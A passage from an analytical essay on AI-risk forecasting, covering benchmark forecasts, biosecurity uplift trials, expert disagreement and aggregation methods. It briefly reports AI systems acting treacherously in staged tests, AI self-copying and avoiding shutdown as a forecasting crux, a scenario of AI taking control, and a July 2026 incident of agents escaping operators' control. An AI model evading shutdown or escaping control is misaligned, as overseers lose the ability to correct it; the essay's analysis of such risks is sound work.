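The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Therefore, neither the superforecasters' poor results on AI nor good results elsewhere are evidence about whether their much lower estimate of extinction is right. A real link could still exist, because with only 38 questions, luck affects everyone's score and pushes any measured correlation towards zero. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial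 general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. The respondents resemble the people whose warnings campaigners quote. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

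| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research problems in machine learning (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
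| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was badly wrong. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have produced only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated the growth in public concern, which barely rose.

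Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for models' ability to act independently, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which they had given a 30% chance. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help in that area. These ratings are OpenAI's judgement of what its models make possible, so they don't show whether the models have caused harm.

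Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-range forecasts as those who expected them later. As in the tournament, short-range accuracy gave no reason to prefer one view of the future over another.

Forecasts that reached further into 2026 fared worse. The writer Benjamin Todd scored about 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, but AI experts had underestimated it too.

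| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |
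| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's, but he gave only a 7% chance of the mathematical result by December 2027. He thinks he went wrong by assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade. He also misread how scores grow. On a test where AI improves at a steady proportional rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects the score to rise by only another two points will forecast far too low.

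The main exceptions were leaders of AI companies. Todd found that advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems become able to take control from humanity, also ran ahead of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. At 75%, an advance that the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take 16 months, which is a small error for one of the most aggressive timetables available. The scenario overestimated AI's ability to repair software and slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

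Reviews that choose different forecasts can reach different verdicts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August and counted four as misses. They included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The ledger follows the most publicized predictions, which tend to be bold, and it scores a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Todd looked mostly at numerical forecasts, where he could measure the size and direction of the error, so his review is the better guide to bias, although he too chose which forecasts to include.

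Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people who said AI would improve very fast have clearly been correct, which makes it more puzzling that daily life has changed so little. Someone's success in forecasting AI test scores is therefore weak support for their forecast of upheaval or catastrophe.

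### A threshold crossed five years early

Biology is the best field for comparing forecasts of capability with forecasts of harm, because researchers have asked experts about both. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. They then estimated the risk if AI passed various tests. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

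Most participants expected AI to match the best group of virologists on the test only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to groups of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best group in April 2025. On questions in their own specialities, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists, according to METR (2026).

Taken at face value, the experts' answers mean that the annual risk had just risen fivefold. The formula for a forecast that averages over two possible futures shows why. If *c* is the chance that AI passes the test in time to matter, and *r* is the risk if it does not,

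0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *r*

Since *r* cannot be negative, *c* can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. An expert who gave both median answers must have thought the test result unlikely, and after learning of it should have moved to 1.5%. (The medians of a group need not fit together as one person's answers should, so this is only a rough reading.)

A later survey shows no such jump. Months after o3 passed the test, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about almost the same event in the same year, and their median forecast was again 0.3%. The two surveys asked different groups, and some people in the later one may not have heard about o3. Still, the result suggests caution about forecasts of how high the risk would be if AI gained a particular ability. People making them may also be picturing a world that differs in other ways, as with forecasts conditional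 on a pause.

The first study also bears on which restrictions to choose. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models also had built-in protection against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these fairly limited measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but nobody has tested that estimate either.

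### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI helps novices carry out experiments, which is different from answering questions about them. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received materials and equipment but no protocols.

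The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 forecasters to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
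| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. People who find a procedure routine may forget how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn, however, that the groups were small and the comparison noisy.

The trial clearly refutes the forecast of 27%. If each novice with AI had a 27% chance of finishing, the chance that four or fewer out of 77 would finish was about one in a million. But the trial does not refute the forecasters' view of AI's relative benefit. Their median forecasts, 27% with AI and 12% without, imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because there were only nine successes in total. Hong and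 colleagues had planned for far more, and at the completion rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results leaned slightly in AI's favour. Among people who could use it, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the rest. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated this after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

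Wrong advice from the models partly explains the low success rate. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often been wrong about how to assemble the DNA. Judging by the trial's records, 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But only 29 had used a workable design in their last attempt, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

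Studies of tasks done on a computer have found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they outperformed experts without AI on three of four tests. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a workable protocol is still some way from producing a virus, but because of this finding, Hong and colleagues' result can't safely be treated as proof that AI gives no practical help.

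Repeating the trial with current models would be the most direct way to settle the matter. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They were assuming slow improvement, the assumption that has most often been wrong in forecasts of AI's test scores.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk of an epidemic. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also estimated the risk if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median was 0.7%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double their initial estimate, presumably because an attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid detection and spread the disease.

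### Public warnings that can now be checked

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists and make the profession obsolete. Radiologists are still at work, and their numbers are forecast to grow. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's explanation from June 2026 that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, so the need for radiologists did not fall. He also said he had misunderstood the job because he had based his idea of it on a former student who "never talked to people" and only interpreted scans.

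Townhall, a conservative opinion site, takes this as a warning against legislating on the basis of such predictions. It is a good reason not to plan hospital staffing around them, but Hinton was less wrong about what the software could do than about its consequences. He says US regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. A legislator would have been wrong to conclude in 2021 that Hinton was a poor judge of AI's abilities.

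Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead writer of *AI 2027*, published an essay in August 2021 forecasting each year through 2026. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI agents that could use a computer and browse the internet for long periods by 2025, and widely used AI assistants in 2026. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots, and by his account billions now do. He also predicted no effect on economic growth by 2026.

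Kokotajlo's main warning about society did not come true. He predicted that a flood of AI propaganda from 2024 would drive political groups into separate online worlds. He now says he basically got this wrong, although he is unsure how large the effect has been, because those who run such campaigns do not publish their results. Collier notes that even people who were relatively sceptical about AI shared the fear.

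He did correctly predict that safety researchers would set up situations in which AI systems could gain by acting treacherously, and that people would then argue over what the results meant. This happened repeatedly in 2025. A staged test is weak evidence of danger outside the laboratory, but the July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents supports the warning that capable systems may escape their operators' control.

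Three or four cases are too few to establish how often warnings about AI prove wrong. Any list of past warnings also over-represents those specific enough to be proved wrong, and it omits harms that nobody foresaw. The record therefore gives no grounds for assuming that warnings about AI are usually exaggerated.

### Errors that cancel

AI test scores have risen faster than most experts expected, while some predicted effects have been smaller or slower to appear. The gap seems widest where people still have to master a physical skill or an organisation has to change how it works. It doesn't appear everywhere, since forecasters also underestimated revenue and user numbers.

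An expert who underestimates the chance that a capability will arrive and overestimates its danger can still produce a forecast that looks reasonable. Suppose an expert gives a dangerous capability a 20% chance of arriving by a certain year, and puts the annual risk of disaster at 1.5% if it arrives and zero if it doesn't. The forecast risk for that year is 0.3%. If the capability then arrives but is only a fifth as dangerous as the expert thought, the actual risk is also 0.3%.

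| What the expert corrects | Chance of the capability | Risk if it arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Only the capability | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Only the effect | 20% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Both | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In this invented case the original forecast was right by luck. The risk estimate would be five times too high if a campaigner counted only the surprising test result, and five times too low if a sceptic counted only the disappointing laboratory trial. It is still unknown whether AI's true effect on epidemics is a fifth of what experts assumed, or larger or smaller. An expert who revises a forecast after a breakthrough should therefore say which of the two numbers has changed, and on what evidence.

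The same problem affects laws that take effect when AI reaches a set level. A rule tied to test scores may take effect well before the danger arises. A rule that requires proof of practical harm depends on evidence that takes longer to produce. Participants in the laboratory trial finished in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and the analysis of the models' mistakes followed in November. By then, newer models had stopped making several of those mistakes.

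## What to do when experts disagree a hundredfold

The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Individual forecasters disagreed far more. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave answers that look like zero on the published graph. The gap is at least a hundredfold, so a policymaker could justify very different laws by choosing whom to ask.

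Forecasters also estimated the chance of a disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

| Forecasters | AI causes, by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die | 2% |
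| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die | 10% |

The 2026 figures come from the regular panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In its slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in its rapid one AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. The fivefold difference suggests that people might agree about the danger if they agreed about the speed of progress. The institute tested a similar idea three years earlier, with disappointing results.

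### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The institute ran it in April and May 2023. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups does not show how far apart experts usually are.

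Participants debated on an online forum whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

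| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170, but argument caused little of the fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

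Such stubbornness is common but not universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether scholars thought collaborations of this kind had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive does not explain it either, because the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

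Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement to four other questions:

- How long will it take AI to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Would killing every person be difficult even for a very advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The two groups also had different views of the world. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. They started from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

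Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. A legislator deciding whether to stop AI development now cannot treat the two views as equivalent, because a sceptic who expects the danger centuries from now can reasonably prefer to wait.

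The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. In one of their illustrations, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average out to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%), as they must if the participant is consistent. An event that would greatly change someone's estimate can therefore do little to settle the argument if it probably won't happen.

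One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were expected to narrow it even less. But the sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would do more to change their minds than theory would. The July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents is roughly that kind of evidence, although the crux required a finding by an evaluation group.

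The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that brings their views together, because if such a question existed, they would probably disagree less already. Policymakers should therefore plan for the disagreement to last.

### Combining five estimates

A common response to disagreement is to combine the estimates, but the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose five experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 12% and 20%.

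The *arithmetic mean* is their sum divided by five, or 7.1%. The *median* is the middle estimate, 3%.

The *geometric mean of odds* requires converting each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The five odds are 0.0010, 0.0040, 0.031, 0.136 and 0.25. The fifth root of their product is 0.021, which converts back to a probability of 0.021/1.021, or 2.1%.

*Cooke's method*, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions:

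1. Experts answer questions from their own field to which the organisers know the answers. For each quantity they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
2. The organisers score calibration by asking how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do as badly by chance. With 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside the ranges. An expert with one too low and two too high scores about 0.8. An expert with four on each side, the mark of overconfidence, scores about 0.006.
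3. They multiply this by a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges, and usually exclude experts whose calibration is very poor.
4. The products become the weights in an average of the experts' answers to the real question.

If the test gave weights of 50%, 30% and 20% to the experts who said 0.4%, 3% and 0.1%, the combined risk would be 1.1%. If it gave those weights to the experts who said 12%, 3% and 20%, it would be 10.9%.

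The last two columns of the table show the effect of a single expert taking an extreme view. One in a billion was the lowest starting estimate among the sceptics in 2023. The 99% is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, as reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

| Method | Original five | 0.1% becomes one in a billion | 20% becomes 99% |
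|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.1% | 7.1% | 22.9% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.1% | 0.13% | 6.5% |
| Cooke, if low forecasters do best on the test | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Cooke, if high forecasters do best on the test | 10.9% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

An analyst can honestly report anything from 1.1% to 10.9% from the original five estimates. A single very confident sceptic can reduce the geometric mean about 16-fold, and one who answers exactly zero reduces it to zero. A very confident pessimist affects the arithmetic mean most. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either of them is, which makes it hard to manipulate but also gives little influence to an extreme expert who happens to be right.

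Supporters of the geometric mean value its consistency. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, so the result is the same whether the experts learn of the evidence before or after an analyst combines their views. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. In the example, it rises to 12.3% if the experts learn first, but to 13.3% if the analyst combines their views first and then doubles the odds.

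*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If two experts say 1% and 10% and nobody knows which to trust, the arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If one mushroom expert gives a 50% chance that a mushroom is deadly and another says one in a billion, the geometric method gives about 1 in 30,000. Few people would eat the mushroom, though, because the first expert may be right. If one of the two must be right and each is equally likely to be, the correct answer is the arithmetic mean, 25%.

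The dispute over extinction resembles the mushroom case, because the two sides hold different theories of what advanced AI would do. That favours the arithmetic mean, but using the mean gives great influence to whoever chooses the participants. In the adversarial collaboration, the final medians were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, which average 10.1%. If the medians were weighted for a panel with nine sceptics to every concerned participant, the average would be 2.1%.

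Cooke's method is meant to remove that influence by weighting experts according to their performance on test questions. Scientists have used it to assess volcanic hazards on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the test questions can closely resemble the real one. For extinction by AI, nobody knows what a relevant test question would be. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so weighting people by that accuracy could raise or lower the combined estimate by chance.

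Narayanan and Kapoor would give superforecasters' estimates more weight than AI experts', because past research found that generalists trained in forecasting outperform specialists. That argument has since weakened, because superforecasters underestimated progress in AI by more than experts did.

### Reporting belief and plausibility separately

A combined figure also doesn't show how much anyone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting two more numbers from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. They are *belief*, the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility*, which is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

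Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the belief that a star will come up is 1/6, or 17%. The three unseen faces could all have stars too, which would make four, so the plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. A person asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three faces they have seen has a star.

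For a catastrophe, the expert divides 100% among certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is then *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). For the die, *C* is 1/6, *N* is 2/6 and *I* is 3/6.

The median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration began at 25%. Lohn shows that two very different states of mind could produce that number:

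| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Almost wholly ignorant | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The well-informed expert is like someone who has inspected every face of a die and knows how many have stars, while the other expert is guessing from a tiny sample. A government might reasonably respond to the second expert's estimate by paying for research, which would do little to change the first expert's.

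The method might also show where opponents agree. Lohn gives an example in which a sceptic says 0.1% and a concerned expert says 25%, yet both have a belief of 0.05%, meaning they see equally little positive evidence of catastrophe. The sceptic thinks there is substantial evidence against it, while the concerned expert thinks almost everything is unknown. We don't know whether the real participants thought this way, because nobody asked them for the extra numbers.

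The nearly ignorant expert's 25% depends on assuming that the unknown 99.6% divides between the two outcomes in the same proportions as the known 0.4%. If the expert instead splits the unknown part equally, the probability is 0.001 + 0.996/2, or 49.9%. For the die, an equal split gives 42% instead of 33%. Evidence theory does not settle which assumption to use, so a policymaker who needs one probability still has to make a judgement.

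Combining experts' forecasts causes further trouble, because the result depends on how the experts treat the remaining probability and on which rule is used to combine them. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, so that neither has evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they instead assign the rest to safety, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. They conflict on the other 0.29. Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.

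So the combined belief can be anywhere from 3% to 32%, a wider range than the different averages gave above. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who debate AI risk have often read the same arguments. Lohn offers another rule for evidence that isn't independent, and acknowledges that the variety of results is an important shortcoming.

The proposal also leaves open which number should trigger action. If high plausibility were enough, governments could restrict almost any technology they knew little about, but if they had to wait for high belief, they could hardly ever act against an unprecedented danger. The most useful part is Lohn's simpler recommendation that policymakers keep asking for the probability, then ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. This helps them recognize when an estimate such as 25% is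 a guess because the expert has little evidence either way.

### Biases in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they discuss only reasons why forecasts of extinction might be too high. Someone trying to estimate the risk also has to look for reasons why the forecasts might be too low.

Experts on AI risk are partly self-selected. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who think it could end the world are more likely to work on safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger. A commenter on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the report's finding that about 42% of experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters.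 Another commenter notes that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

Selection can also lower estimates. People who think a technology is too dangerous may refuse to build it, leaving the work to people who worry less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew more, or perhaps only worried people read that research. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Superforecasters may have a different bias, because they built their reputations on short-range questions, where expecting little change is often a good strategy.

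Narayanan and Kapoor say that a high estimate has become a sign of commitment to the cause among safety researchers. A low estimate can presumably signal commitment among sceptics too. One tournament participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

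Some direct evidence points to distorted judgement among the most worried. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Their own forecasts were extreme over the long range but not the short range. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. This could also apply to sceptics, whose forecasts about 2100 will not be tested soon either.

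**Commercial interest.** Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some people alarm may be partly a marketing strategy. A warning that a product could take over the world also advertises its power, and an established company might welcome licences that smaller rivals cannot afford. But a company that would lose its main product under a ban has a reason to play down the risk, so readers cannot tell from motive alone which way an estimate is wrong. A forecast is harder to dismiss as salesmanship when the forecaster gives something up over it, as Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic, though a sincere forecaster can still be mistaken.

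The tournament's published medians can anchor people's estimates. Someone who would otherwise have said 30% may move down towards 3%, and someone who would have said 0.01% may move up. Organisers can reduce this risk by collecting each person's own estimate and reasons before showing them anybody else's, although some people may already know the medians.

Nobody has measured these biases well enough to correct for them. A reader who lowers every estimate because worried people volunteer, or raises every estimate because companies want to sell products, is adding another guess to the original one.

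### What a wide range can rule out

Véliz writes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless," which suggests they tell us little about the world. The disagreement does show that many of the forecasters must be badly wrong, but not that all of them are. In Tetlock's long-range study, specialists in nuclear proliferation and people from other fields also disagreed, and the specialists were much more accurate. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

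A range of forecasts can be informative even if we have no idea where in it the true value lies, as long as the whole range is high enough to matter. The lower of the two medians in the adversarial collaboration was 0.12%, or about 1 in 800, which amounts to roughly 10 million expected deaths in a world population of about 8.2 billion. Several sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

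This reply is weaker against the most confident sceptics. The lowest final estimate in their group was one in a million, or about 8,200 expected deaths over the rest of the century. Many ordinary hazards kill more people than that. To conclude from the range of estimates that the danger can't be ignored, a reader needs a reason to give that forecaster little weight. Averaging provides one, because even a 1% chance that the concerned group's 20% estimate is right contributes 0.2 percentage points to the overall risk.

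Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the danger. A reader replied beneath their essay that this claim is uncertain too, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. A legislator can test a proposal against both demands by asking whether its benefits would outweigh its harms at a risk of 0.12% and at 20%. The experts' disagreement affects the decision only if the two answers differ. Averaging the forecasts doesn't resolve that disagreement, so the legislator still has to judge whose reasons are better.

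## How epidemic forecasts have fared

People who distrust forecasts of AI catastrophe often point to epidemiology, a field with long experience of predicting disasters and a reputation for exaggerating them. Much of that reputation comes from a few episodes. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) cites three from before the pandemic: bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 and the swine flu of 2009. Sceptics often add the American vaccination drive of 1976. Where any of these four episodes has a famous number, that number was not a forecast of what would probably happen.

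### The pandemic that was due in 1976

Early in 1976, flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Blood tests showed that about 200 young men had caught a swine virus, and one or two died, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by a man who was then the new head of the government's infectious disease institute. Scientists thought the virus descended directly from the 1918 pandemic virus, because survivors of that pandemic had antibodies to the swine virus.

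Nobody published a range of expected deaths. The argument for acting rested on the connection to 1918 and on a reference class of past flu pandemics. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the flu researcher Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that February that flu pandemics come every 11 years. The last two, in 1957 and 1968, were 11 years apart. By the usual count, the next came in 2009, after 41 years. In 2005, the same newspaper suggested that another pandemic might be due because there had been none for 37 years. The length of the gap is of little use for forecasting if eight years and 37 years without a pandemic both mean that one is due.

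In 1976, President Gerald Ford's administration set out to vaccinate the whole country against a new swine flu virus found at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. The episode is an unusually clear false alarm because the virus had disappeared months before the first injections in October, so the vaccine could not have stopped it. The scientists were right that a new virus might cause a pandemic, but it was a mistake to go ahead with mass vaccination when the virus had not reappeared for months.

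### BSE: 50 deaths or 150,000

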